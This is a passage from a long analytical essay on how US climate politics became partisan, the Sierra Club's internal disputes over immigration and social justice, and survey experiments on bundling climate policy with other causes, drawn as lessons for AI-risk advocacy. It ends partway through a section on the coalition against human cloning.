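Republican leaders in the 1980s were hostile to environmentalists on some questions and helpful on others. Ronald Reagan sided with the Sagebrush Rebellion, a western movement that wanted more development on public land. His candidacy alarmed the League of Conservation Voters so much that it endorsed Jimmy Carter in 1980. In 1984 the League and the Sierra Club both endorsed Walter Mondale. Yet in 1988 the Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out gases that destroy the ozone layer, and Reagan called it "a monumental achievement". His administration was also the main architect of the UN panel that summarises climate science, as Heninger recounts in AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*.

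Al Gore's part began when the Reagan administration tried to cut a new climate research programme. Gore had studied climate science under Roger Revelle, an early researcher of global warming, and he led House hearings against the cuts and got some of them reversed. Climate became a national story in the summer of 1988, when drought and fires coincided with testimony from James Hansen, a NASA scientist, that he was "99 percent certain" the greenhouse effect had arrived. Many other climate scientists thought this went beyond the evidence, and a few said so in public.

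Environmental groups then took up climate as a main cause, partly because people who wanted to save tropical forests, conserve energy or clean the air could all present their proposals as ways to cut carbon dioxide. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, said that campaigners for energy conservation should "try to ride the global warming issue". He thought the resulting policies would be right even if the theory of global warming turned out to be wrong. This reasoning is respectable, since saving energy has other benefits, but it gave opponents grounds to suspect that climate science was a pretext for policies environmentalists already wanted.

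Fossil fuel producers and manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to fight climate policy. By the time it closed in 2001, it had spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions. The industry also paid conservative think tanks to publish work that cast doubt on climate science. The Marshall Institute published the first sceptical study by a major conservative think tank in 1991, and for several years it produced most of the few that came out each year. Most of the other think tanks had no public position on climate change until about 1996.

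In 1992, national Republicans were still willing to sign international climate agreements. George H. W. Bush's administration supported the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and the Senate considered the treaty so uncontroversial that it did not record individual votes.

### The 1993 energy tax and the Kyoto Protocol

Bill Clinton chose Gore as running mate in 1992, and the new administration soon proposed the BTU tax, a charge on energy, measured in British thermal units, rather than on carbon. It exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which also produce very little carbon dioxide. Industries asked for exemptions, and each concession weakened the tax and encouraged others to ask. Congress eventually passed a much smaller tax on petrol instead.

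Republicans won the House in 1994 for the first time in forty years, and Heninger reports that supporting the BTU energy tax hurt members electorally. Democrats also faced a National Rifle Association campaign over a ban on assault weapons, and Newt Gingrich had turned hundreds of local races into one national campaign. It is hard to say how many seats Democrats lost because of the tax, but Republicans had learned that they could oppose an environmental policy and win.

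In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. The resolution opposed any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions but not those of developing countries. That December, negotiators in Kyoto were close to failure when Gore flew in on the last day to help save the agreement. The Kyoto Protocol set no limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate.

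The argument over the Kyoto treaty seems to have caused partisan sorting on climate change. Sorting cannot explain why the Senate would not accept the treaty, because Democrats voted for the Byrd–Hagel resolution as readily as Republicans did. The administration ran a publicity campaign for the treaty, and conservative think tanks sharply increased their output against it. Polls taken before and after found that total support for action had not changed, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it.

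### The case against one-sided alliances

Heninger concludes that the split was avoidable. Environmentalists and climate scientists allied themselves with congressional Democrats, above all Gore, and did not seriously look for a rising Republican to also work with. Fossil fuel companies found allies among Republicans. Democrats then proposed badly designed measures that Republicans could easily campaign against. Most conservative think tanks had no position on climate in the early 1990s, so environmentalists might have won some of them over. Heninger wrote partly for people campaigning on AI risk, who have often cited climate change as a warning.

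A critic who wrote a mock peer review of Heninger's full report would have rejected it. The critic accepted that Gore and Clinton had probably contributed to the split, but they were politicians, and the critic found very little in the report about what environmental groups had done. The critic saw very little evidence that Republicans were available as partners, and none that the groups had worked only with Democrats. The critic also objected that the report didn't describe a realistic alternative, such as which Republican could have played Gore's part. Without Gore, perhaps neither party would have taken serious action on climate. The critic suggested instead that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had irreconcilable interests and were each strong enough to win over a party. On this account, the fight broke out in the 1990s because that was when governments first proposed policies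 that would cost the companies a lot of money.

Karol supplies some of the evidence about the environmental movement that the critic found missing. The League of Conservation Voters has endorsed every Democratic presidential nominee since 1980 and the Sierra Club every one since 1984, both for reasons that had little to do with climate. By the early 1990s, environmental groups gave nearly all their campaign money to Democrats. The movement did lean Democratic, and earlier than Heninger's history suggests. Heninger describes the Sierra Club as mostly staying out of party politics until 1992, which is hard to reconcile with its endorsement of Mondale in 1984.

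The timing of environmental groups' alliance with Democrats makes it harder to blame the alliance for the loss of Republican voters. Republican support for environmental spending rose through the 1980s, after the League of Conservation Voters and the Sierra Club had taken sides in presidential elections. If those endorsements repelled Republicans, the effect took about a decade to appear. It is also unclear whether the groups turned away from Republicans first or Republicans turned away from them. The League stopped short of a formal endorsement in 1976, although it called Gerald Ford "hopeless", and gave one in 1980 because it feared Reagan.

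Later attempts to work with Republicans were disappointing. John McCain co-sponsored a national cap-and-trade bill to limit emissions and let companies trade permits within that limit. He endorsed the idea as the Republican presidential candidate in 2008 but dropped it in the next Congress. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who favoured a carbon tax, lost a 2010 primary badly, though he had also angered conservatives by voting for the bank bailout and against sending more troops to Iraq. By February 2018 the House had a Climate Solutions Caucus with 36 members from each party. Only three of its Republicans signed a letter asking Donald Trump to stay in the Paris climate agreement, and its Republicans had a median League of Conservation Voters rating of 9 out of 100 in 2017. These efforts suggest that support from individual Republicans is of limited use if the rest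 of their party punishes or ignores them. But they began after the parties had split on the issue, so they don't show that the same approach would have failed in 1990.

### What politicians did to public opinion

The best support for Heninger's argument comes from research on party cues. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014, and used software to track what each party's politicians said about climate in the news. Scepticism among Republican voters moved with those messages, especially the ones from Democrats. Republicans seem to have become more sceptical partly in reaction to Democrats championing the cause. A survey experiment with 3,000 Americans gave similar evidence.

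Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared conservatives' views on climate change and evolution, two questions on which many of them reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news closely were more sceptical about climate change than those who did not, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. In the 1990s, before journalists presented climate as a party dispute, attentive conservatives had been more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. These findings count against the idea that Republican doubts about climate simply reflect a general suspicion of science. Tesler's experiment also suggested that fewer Americans would doubt human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress accepted it.

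These studies suggest that Republican allies would have helped environmental groups and that Democratic allies had a downside. They are weaker evidence on whether the groups could have avoided that downside. The messages Merkley and Stecula measured came from politicians, and a Democratic president who wants an energy tax will talk about it regardless of the Sierra Club's other alliances. Heninger's remedy of courting both parties would have added Republican voices, but Gore would still have spoken about climate change.

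Some of the change may have had little to do with climate. The sociologists Erik Johnson and Philip Schwadel found in polls on environmental spending from 1973 to 2014 that Republican support tends to fall when a Democrat becomes president. Johnson explains in Washington State University's *Public support for environmental spending hinges on White House* that Republicans then expect the government to overreach. Support recovered under Reagan and the first President Bush. Starting from the 70% figure for 1990 therefore makes the later decline look larger, since Republicans had held the White House for almost ten years and some decline was likely once Clinton took office. This pattern can't fully explain the change, because the gap between the parties kept growing under George W. Bush.

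### Oil, coal and the comparison with other countries

Oil and gas producers gave 62% of their federal campaign money to Republicans in 1990, and coal companies gave 59%, even though Democrats controlled both houses of Congress. Lobbies often favour whoever is in power. Commercial banks, for instance, gave slightly more to Democrats. Fossil fuel companies already leaned Republican before anyone had proposed the BTU tax, and according to Karol they moved overwhelmingly to the Republicans afterwards. Oil and gas contributions also rose from $12.3 million in 1990 to $104.8 million in 2016, more than quadrupling after inflation.

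Voters had moved as well. In the early 1970s, workers in energy and mining were a slightly larger share of the population in places that elected Democrats to Congress. By 2015, their share was three times as large in places that elected Republicans as in places that elected Democrats. The main reason was that white southerners moved to the Republican Party, a shift that environmentalists did not cause and could not have prevented. Much of the oil country of Texas, Louisiana and Oklahoma became Republican as part of that shift.

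Jobs in polluting industries have a small effect on how people vote. *Climate Politics in the United States* (Bombardini, Finan and colleagues, 2025) compared neighbourhoods within the same congressional districts, where voters faced the same candidates, between 2000 and 2020. The Democratic margin was about 0.6 points lower where the share of jobs in high-carbon industries was 1.75 percentage points higher. That can decide a close race, but it can't produce a 62-point gap between the parties' voters. If fossil fuel interests divided the country, they did it mainly through politicians, donors and think tanks.

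The ozone treaty is a useful comparison because the same Republican president and some of the same senators dealt with both problems. A few chemical companies made the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and they could sell substitutes, while oil and coal companies had no substitute for their main product. Regulation would therefore have cost oil and coal companies more, which explains the difference in politics at least as well as anything environmentalists did.

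Heninger's strongest reply is that other countries also have oil companies and conservative parties. AI Impacts notes that in a 2021 Pew survey of 17 wealthy economies, the gap between left and right on climate change was almost twice as large in the United States as anywhere else, while Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had no significant gap. South Korea and France are about as divided by party as the United States on other matters, so general polarisation isn't the cause either.

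There are two reasons to be careful with this comparison. Pew asked people whether they would change how they live and work to help limit climate change, and someone can be willing to do that and still oppose a carbon tax. Also, six of the seven places without a gap produce little oil, gas or coal, as one would expect if fossil fuel interests caused the gap. Britain is the exception, and it was long Heninger's best example because its Conservatives kept supporting climate policy after American Republicans stopped. But in October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal Britain's main climate law.

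Conflicting interests probably made some partisan split over climate change very likely, and politicians' choices determined when it came and how deep it was. Environmental groups helped tie their cause to the Democrats, but there is no good evidence that they could have kept Republican support by acting differently.

### Fewer laws after 1990

Heninger argues that the split, whatever its cause, hurt the environmental movement. To test this, Heninger counted major federal environmental laws since 1945, using a 2013 congressional summary of the statutes that the Environmental Protection Agency administers and a Library of Congress guide, then adding major amendments and forerunners from Wikipedia. Congress passed clearly more of these laws from the 1960s to the 1980s than in the decades before or since.

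The pattern fits the argument but does not prove it. Once basic environmental laws such as the Clean Air Act are in place, Congress may need to pass fewer new ones, although the list also counts amendments. Heninger did not compare environmental law with other subjects, so a general slowdown in Congress would produce the same pattern. The list is also built around the Environmental Protection Agency, so it probably misses climate policies that work through the tax system.

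Treaties followed a similar course. The Senate approved four environmental treaties unanimously in the 1970s and 1980s, but between 1989 and 2001 presidents signed four that it never approved, including Kyoto. Later presidents relied on agreements that did not need Senate approval, and these proved easy to leave. Barack Obama joined the Paris agreement, Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025.

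Even so, the Senate could approve a climate treaty when business wanted one. In September 2022 it voted 69 to 27 for the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. American manufacturers supported it because they already made the replacements.

### The Inflation Reduction Act and its partial repeal

The largest climate law in American history passed in 2022 without a single Republican vote. An earlier failure helps explain how that was possible. In 2009 the House passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have created a national cap-and-trade system. Only 211 of the 255 Democrats voted for it, as Bombardini and colleagues note, and it needed its eight Republican votes to pass. In the Senate, its supporters spent as much effort on doubtful Democrats as on Republicans, and the bill died in 2010. Democrats controlled the presidency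 and both chambers at the time, so disagreement among Democrats hurt the bill as much as the division between the parties did.

Over the next twelve years the Democrats became more united. They lost seats in coal and oil regions and gained them in places with many educated professionals. Conflict between trade unions and environmental groups eased. Advocacy groups put less effort into persuading reluctant politicians and more into mobilising people who already cared, sometimes behind broader programmes such as the Green New Deal. These changes deepened the partisan divide, but they also made climate a higher priority for Democrats when they held power.

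The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered roughly $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly as tax credits for clean power, electric cars and manufacturing. Democrats passed it through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve taxes and spending by simple majority. The Senate was split 50–50, so they needed all of their senators, including Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who won concessions to the fossil fuel industry. Environmental justice groups objected to those concessions, but the coalition held together. If Democrats had waited for Republican votes, the law would almost certainly not have passed. Its passage is the best evidence that a cause can gain from belonging to one party, and one would not have predicted it from Heninger's count of laws.

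Because reconciliation covers only taxes and spending, a later majority could also use it to cancel almost everything in the act without needing 60 votes. In July 2025 Republicans used it to cut back the act, in a bill that passed the Senate on the vice president's tie-breaking vote and without any Democratic support. The bill ended tax credits for buyers of electric cars that September, and for home solar panels and insulation at the end of the year. New wind and solar projects could still qualify for credits if developers began construction by 4 July 2026 or had them running by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, large batteries and carbon capture survived, with restrictions on projects that depend on China.

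Supporters of the 2022 act had hoped that investment in Republican areas would protect it. Shortly after it passed, four solidly Republican states (Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas) had 38% of the country's clean power capacity. The investment gave the act some protection. A few Republican senators won a gentler end to the wind and solar credits, but nearly all of them then voted for the bill. The credits that lasted were mostly for technologies that Republicans already liked or that oil companies could use. The projects that developers had already built with the money also remain.

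Regulation has been even less secure. The Environmental Protection Agency moved to reverse its endangerment finding, the formal judgement that allows it to regulate carbon emissions as a pollutant. According to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*, state and local policy will probably become more important as a result.

House Democrats want to restore the clean energy credits, Inside Climate News reported in 2026, but Democrats are less sure how much to talk about climate change. According to Inside Climate News' *Are 'Climate Hushers' Lurking in the Democratic Party?*, a Democratic think tank has suggested putting affordability first, and some politicians have adjusted their message. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island told Democrats in January 2026 to ignore calls to stop talking about climate. If Merkley and Stecula are right, Republican voters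 might become less hostile if Democrats said less about it. But Democrats passed the 2022 act because climate had become one of their priorities, and it may be hard to keep it a priority while saying little about it.

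## The Sierra Club and the causes it took up and dropped

Environmental groups had to choose which politicians and which other causes to support. The Sierra Club, which the conservationist John Muir founded in 1892, changed its position on other causes several times. Until the 1990s it wanted the US population to stop growing. It then declared itself neutral on immigration, later supported citizenship for immigrants without legal status, and by 2020 had taken up racial justice. Its record is relevant to some AI safety advocates' argument that a group should have only one cause. Members elect the Club's board and can force a ballot on its policies, so vote counts exist for part of this history.

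### Population growth and the votes on immigration

The Club's old policy was to stabilise population "first in the United States and then in the rest of the world", according to *Immigration and the Sierra Club*, from the Center for Immigration Studies. The Center wants less immigration and regrets that the policy changed, but the goal was common among conservationists in the 1960s. As immigration accounted for more of the country's population growth, the policy implied limiting it. In February 1996 the board voted to take no position on how many immigrants the United States should admit.

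Members who disagreed formed Sierrans for U.S. Population Stabilization and collected enough signatures to force a vote in 1998. Their proposal, Alternative A, called for the Club to press for less immigration. Under the board's Alternative B, the Club would stay neutral on immigration and work on the causes of population growth worldwide, such as poverty and lack of birth control. High Country News' *Give me your tired, your poor, your huddled masses* reported that B won 60% to 40%, with 78,069 votes cast. About 15% of members voted, which was normal for the Club.

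The case for A rested mostly on population growth. At the birth and immigration rates of the time, the United States would gain 125 million people in fifty years, putting more pressure on forests, rivers and wilderness. A's supporters also suspected the board's motives. One member, Georgie Geyer, wrote that it wanted to "placate Latino and other ethnic groups". Supporters of B replied that environmentalists should blame polluting companies and middle-class consumption, and that the way to reduce migration was to deal with the poverty that made people leave home. Michael Fischer, a former executive director, worried that an institution of mostly white, comfortable people could not take up immigration without seeming to protect its own status or, at worst, seeming racist.

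Both proposals had respectable supporters. The biologist E. O. Wilson backed A, while even Zero Population Growth backed B. But some of A's allies were an embarrassment to its campaign. The Political Ecology Group, which opposed A, documented links between A's backers and anti-immigration groups that had been known to advocate eugenics or race-based population control. A board member of the largest anti-immigration group, who had once been an officer of the Club, put more than $100,000 into the campaign. Another outside organisation urged its members to join the Club in time to vote. Nobody knows how many votes A lost because of these connections, and it might well have failed without them, since none of the Club's chapters endorsed it.

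The losing side then tried to win control of the board. Three prominent supporters of immigration limits had won seats by 2003, and The Washington Times (2004) counted five sympathetic directors out of fifteen. Three more would have given them a majority. In The Seattle Times' *Immigration dispute spawns factions, anger in Sierra Club* (2004), Paul Watson, a new director who led the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, called it "a cowardly act" to stay neutral on the most critical issue affecting the environment. The insurgents had also attracted animal-rights advocates. In the Los Angeles Times' *Election Becomes a Fight Over Sierra Club's Future*, Carl Pope, the club's executive director, said that 18% of members hunted or fished and might leave if the animal-rights agenda won.

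Outsiders again tried to influence the result. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group that campaigned against the insurgents, reports in *A 'Takeover' Timeline* that an anti-immigration publisher asked its readers to join the Club and vote. The Club sent members a ballot with an "urgent election notice" that warned of outside groups and mentioned racist websites that had promoted the immigration-control candidates. Several losing candidates thought the notice was unfair, including one who did not favour immigration limits.

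More than 22% of the Club's 757,000 members voted, the highest turnout in its history. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Migrant Slate Rejected by Sierra Club* (2004) reported that each of the leadership's five candidates received over 110,000 votes. Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado and the best-known insurgent, got 13,090. Gaylord Nelson, one of the founders of Earth Day, had sided with the insurgents, and the environmental lawyer Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had opposed them. The Club's neutrality on immigration apparently did not extend to party politics. Its president, Larry Fahn, said that it could now get back to its core mission of protecting the planet, and that the most important task that year was defeating President Bush.

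In 2005 members rejected lower limits on migration by 102,455 votes to 19,898, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sierra Club Members Vote to Stay Neutral in the Immigration Debate*. Support for limits had fallen from about 31,000 votes (40%) in 1998 to 16%, although many more people voted in 2005. Some members may have changed their minds after seeing who else supported the idea. But the ballot wording had also changed, and one of the campaigners for limits said that sympathetic members had quit in frustration and that the Club's leaders had outspent his side 20 to 1.

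### David Gelbaum's money

During the 2004 campaign, Lamm and another candidate demanded to know who had given the Club more than $100 million anonymously. *2 Candidates Fault Sierra Club Finances* (Los Angeles Times, 2004) reported that, according to tax forms, the Club's foundation had received $47.9 million in 2000 and $53.6 million in 2001, each more than double what it had raised in any of the previous four years. The candidates suspected that the donors were behind the campaign against them. Pope denied that any of the anonymous donors was pressuring the Club, and said they had not told it how they felt about the dispute.

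Six months after the election, *The Man Behind the Land* (Weiss, 2004) identified the donor as David Gelbaum, a mathematician who had made a fortune in hedge funds. Gelbaum denied any part in the election but said he had warned Pope in 1994 or 1995 that if the Club ever came out against immigration, "they would never get a dollar from me". His grandfather had come to America to escape the persecution of Jews in Ukraine. In 1994 Gelbaum gave more than $180,000 to fight Proposition 187, a California measure to deny schooling and health care to illegal immigrants.

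Fear of losing Gelbaum's money could explain why Pope and a few other officials resisted the insurgents so hard, but not why most members agreed with them. People who regret the Club's change of policy attribute it to Gelbaum's warning, which came a year or two before the board chose neutrality and so could have influenced the decision. Pope's statement in March 2004 is also hard to reconcile with the warning, unless Pope thought a ten-year-old remark did not count. But Gelbaum was not yet the Club's largest donor in the mid-1990s, and the big gifts came four years or more after the board's decision. More importantly, the members voted for neutrality three times, and the first two votes came before Gelbaum's name was public. The Club's own president said in 2004 that he did not know the donors' names.

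### From neutrality to a path to citizenship

In April 2013 the Sierra Club's board voted unanimously to support a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. Gelbaum's money is a poor explanation for this decision, because the ACLU, a civil liberties group he also funded, had announced in December 2009 that he was greatly reducing his gifts to it and to the Sierra Club Foundation.

The board's first reason was environmental. According to the text published by ENEWSPF (2013), at least 11 million people lived in the country without legal status, many of them in places with dirty air and water, and they needed "the voice to fight polluters". The second reason was that the Club wanted Latino and Asian American voters as partners, and many people in their communities could not vote. Sierra Club's *A Path to the Future* (2013) cites the Club's own polling, in which 90% of Latino voters preferred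 clean energy to fossil fuels, and a California study in which 74% of Asian Americans accepted climate science.

In 2005, opponents of immigration limits argued that taking a position would alienate trade unions and civil rights groups, according to myMotherLode, a Californian news site. By 2013, the wish to keep such allies had become a reason to take a position. Mock (2013), in *How the Sierra Club Learned to Love Immigration*, welcomed a "definitive break" with the past. The board was more cautious and said it was "not modifying the underlying policy on immigration", according to the Center for Immigration Studies' *A Brief Chronology of the Sierra Club's Retreat from the Immigration-Population Connection*. The board's claim is defensible, since citizenship for people already in the country is a different question from how many more to admit. Still, the board had now entered the immigration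 debate, although Fahn had read the 2005 result as proof that members did not want "to get into the toxic immigration issue".

The Club's language became less cautious over the next few years. Sierra Club (2017) called immigrants "our natural allies". By June 2021 the Club was describing its own history on immigration as "rooted in exclusion and racism" (Sierra Club, 2021), a judgement that also applied to the 40% of voters who had supported Alternative A.

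### Racial justice, layoffs and a dispute over the cause

In 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the Club published a blog post that criticised John Muir's early writings about Black and Indigenous people. Some of its leaders felt the Club had abandoned a legacy to be proud of. Ben Jealous, a former president of the civil rights organisation NAACP, took over as executive director in early 2023. The Club faced a $40 million budget deficit that year, and Jealous oversaw three rounds of layoffs that cut about 10% of the staff, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. In June 2025 more than 100 employees told the board they doubted that Jealous was ready to lead the Club through a second Trump administration, as Brown (2025) reported in the *New York Times*. Jealous went on leave in July, and the board later fired him.

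That November, Fahrenthold and Brown (2025) blamed the Club's troubles on its agenda in *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*. They wrote that its leaders, who had plenty of donations during Trump's first term, took up racial justice, labour rights, gay rights and immigrant rights, and that the Club then lost supporters, money and influence. They reported that it gave $3.6 million to federal campaigns in 2020 and nothing in 2024. Legal Planet's *What the Hell Happened to the Sierra Club?* (2025) accepted this explanation and said the leaders might have fatally injured the organisation.

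Loren Blackford, Jealous's successor, disputed many of the figures. In *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage* (2025), Blackford says that the Club spent $1.5 million on the 2024 elections and never had 108 employees working only on equity. Blackford counts 3.38 million members and supporters, including people on active email lists, and says that comparison with earlier years is difficult because the Club has changed how it counts them. Blackford also says that the Club raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017. Donations peaked in 2019 because of a fundraising campaign whose multi-year gifts all counted as that year's income.

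Some of these replies are less reassuring than they sound. Even $1.5 million is less than half of what the newspaper reported for 2020, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of spending. Consumer prices rose by about 28% between 2017 and 2024, so an extra $20 million would beat inflation only if the Club had raised less than about $70 million in 2017. Its annual budget was already $100 million in 2005. In fairness to Blackford, donations to groups like the Club were unusually high in 2017, the first year of Trump's first term.

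That surge is the main rival explanation. David Karpf, a scholar of social movements who sits on the Club's board, argues in *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement* (2025) that supporters rush to help when a hostile president first wins and are less shocked the second time. He says the same happened under Reagan. He attributes more than half of the Club's internal trouble to the pandemic, which moved meetings online and wore away the trust a volunteer organisation depends on. He also thinks the newspaper confused matters such as staff pay and a badly introduced complaints procedure with the Club's campaigns, which in his view never stopped concentrating on climate.

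Karpf is defending an organisation he helps to run, but the timing partly supports him. The Club backed a path to citizenship in 2013 and had its best year for donations in 2019, so that position cannot have driven many donors away. The surge may have caused both the wider agenda and the layoffs, if the Club took on staff and causes while money was plentiful and could not pay for them when it ran short. If so, groups that kept to environmental issues should have shrunk about as much as the Club did. Karpf mentions that other organisations have had similar problems with volunteers, but neither he nor Blackford gives figures for those organisations.

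Jealous is also an imperfect example of a leader who narrowed the Club's appeal. At Stanford in 2025, a few months before going on leave, he called for "uncomfortably large coalitions" and spoke fondly of the bipartisan Sierra Club he had grown up with. The complaints that led to his downfall came from staff, managers and volunteers, according to Inside Climate News' *Layoffs, Votes of No Confidence and a Leader on Leave*, and at least some were about how he ran the organisation.

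Finally, Karpf argues that the Club has always been accused of losing focus. For about its first sixty years, it worked almost entirely on public land. When it took up pesticides in the 1960s, one director dismissed Rachel Carson, whose book had warned about them, as "some woman who is not a scientist". Few environmentalists would side with that director now. But pesticides poison rivers and wildlife, which the Club already wanted to protect, and the link between wilderness and a minimum wage or gay rights is much less direct. Blackford answers that environmentalists will win little if only a narrow group cares about the environment, and that they need other movements' help to protect free speech and the rule of law.

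### Experiments on bundling

Too many things affect the Club's finances for them to show whether combining causes attracts or repels people. Survey experiments isolate the effect better, but they measure support for policies, not whether members will renew their membership.

One common method is the conjoint experiment, which shows people invented policy packages that differ in several features at once. One package might combine a clean electricity standard with a $15 minimum wage, and another a carbon tax with free college. A computer chooses the features at random, so packages with and without the minimum wage are, on average, alike in every other way. Any difference in support between them is therefore the effect of the minimum wage. *International climate adaptation assistance*, a Swiss study that used the method, notes that conjoint results have closely matched real popular votes, but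 that critics doubt how well any survey experiment reflects real situations.

Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes tested 40 policies in two conjoint experiments with 2,476 Americans for *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (2020). Adding economic measures to a climate package raised support by 12 percentage points on average and did not put Republicans off, according to their summary in Common Dreams (2020). A job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers and unionised clean energy jobs each added between 6 and 14 points, according to the Climate Advocacy Lab piece of the same title. Social measures such as affordable housing and a $15 minimum wage added 11 points on average. Government-run health insurance and free college made packages more popular overall but lost Republican support. The additions raised support particularly strongly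 among people of colour, whom the Sierra Club had been trying to reach.

A later experiment was less encouraging. Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, divided 2,521 adults at random into five groups. One group rated four climate policies alone, and each of the others rated the same policies with something added. The scale ran from 0 for strong opposition to 1 for strong support, in steps of a third. None of the additions raised support:

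| Added to the climate policies | Change in average support | Gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.27 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| Social justice | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| A pause in new environmental regulations | −0.08 | 0.13 |

Support would fall by 0.05 if 15 people in every 100 moved down a step, for example from slight support to slight opposition. The social justice measures were commissions to monitor how policies affect women, minorities or marginalised communities, and a rule reserving a quarter of infrastructure contracts for businesses owned by women or minorities. They reduced support among conservatives and did not significantly raise it among liberals. The pause in regulation, which was meant to attract conservatives, did not significantly raise their support, and it narrowed the gap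 between the two sides only because liberals liked the package less. An ally's demand can therefore make a policy both less polarising and less popular.

Differences between the two studies may explain some of the disagreement. Marshall and colleagues made half their sample conservative and used simple pairs of policies, while Bergquist and colleagues used longer packages. The policies they added also differed. Matt Burgess, a co-author of the later study, told UC Santa Barbara that the average American is economically liberal and socially conservative, so redistribution should have wider appeal than social justice. The evidence for bundling is strongest for jobs, wages and housing, which many voters could expect to benefit from. The racial justice and equity work that drew criticism to the Sierra Club looks more like the additions that lost support.

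Longer policy packages have mixed effects. *Effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy*, a conjoint study of 9,115 people in the United States and Germany, found that people expected packages of food and transport policies to work better than single measures but to restrict their lives more. Packages could also draw attention to their costliest parts, but combining unpopular measures with popular ones could still raise support for the whole.

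### The Green New Deal

The best-known attempt at bundling was the Green New Deal, a resolution that two Democrats, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey, introduced in February 2019. It combined a ten-year shift to clean energy with promises about jobs, union rights and education. *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) reports surveys of voters taken shortly before the Green New Deal became famous and again four months later.

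The first survey, of 966 registered voters in late 2018, described the Green New Deal without naming a party. Among respondents, 82% had never heard of the plan and 81% liked the description, including 64% of Republicans. By the second survey, of 1,097 voters in spring 2019, 59% had heard of it. Democrats still supported it, but support among conservative Republicans had fallen from 57% to 32%. Among Republicans who watched Fox News more than once a week, support fell from 54% to 22%, according to Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal?*.

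Republicans who had heard the most about the plan liked it least, and Gustafson and colleagues suspect a "Fox News effect". Fox may be only part of the cause. As Business Insider points out, regular Fox viewers may follow politics more closely than other Republicans and hear the same criticism elsewhere. They may also have learned things they disliked about the plan, such as its scale, that a short, neutral description had not conveyed.

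This finding and that of Bergquist and colleagues can both be right, and Parrish Bergquist worked on both studies. The conjoint experiments tested how people responded to the contents of a policy package, without linking it to a party. Gustafson and colleagues followed a real proposal while politicians and broadcasters told voters who was behind it. The conjoint experiments ran in summer 2019, after Republican support for the Green New Deal had already collapsed, and Republicans still did not object to some of the things it promised.

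McConnell (2022), in *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue*, tested the effect of the name in a survey of 1,203 people in rural counties of eleven western states. Calling a bundled climate policy "the Green New Deal" lowered support for it by 9.1 percentage points, even though the question named no party or politician. Mentioning the effects of climate change on the region did not reverse the drop. Fewer than 1% of the people the survey tried to reach completed it, and only about a third of the region's rural residents were Democrats, so the figure may not apply elsewhere. Still, the drop is close in size to the gains that Bergquist and colleagues found from adding economic measures, which suggests that a party label can cancel much of the support a popular bundle gains.

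The party label might have hurt a narrower plan just as much, and neither study tested this. McConnell compared two descriptions of the same bundled policy, and Gustafson and colleagues had no climate-only proposal from the same Democrats to compare with the Green New Deal. The cap-and-trade bills of the previous decade included no job guarantee or union programme, and Republicans abandoned those too.

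## The alliance of left and religious right against human cloning

In 2001 and 2002, anti-abortion groups campaigned alongside feminists, environmentalists and left-wing writers for a law against cloning human embryos. This alliance is the closest precedent for pairings in AI politics such as the joint appearance of Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. *What Cloning Has Wrought* (Fenoglio, 2001) cites a Gallup poll of May 2001 in which 89% of Americans said human cloning should not be allowed. The House passed a complete ban by more than 100 votes and President George W. Bush supported it, but the Senate never voted on it.

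### Jeremy Rifkin's religious coalitions

By then, Jeremy Rifkin, an author who campaigned against biotechnology through the Foundation on Economic Trends, had worked with religious leaders for almost twenty years. In June 1983 he released a resolution against altering the human germline, the genes people pass on to their children. Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* (1983) lists signers from Jerry Falwell, who led the conservative Moral Majority, to Jim Wallis of the left-leaning Sojourners community.

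Some signers disagreed with the resolution they had signed. It ruled out germline engineering even to cure disease, but Falwell's spokesman told the *Washington Post* that the Moral Majority would not object to eliminating Tay-Sachs disease that way, and he suggested a federal commission to control the technology. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate in biology, accused the signers of ignoring the suffering of children with genetic diseases, but he too favoured a commission, which the resolution had not proposed (Hilts, 1983, *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes*).

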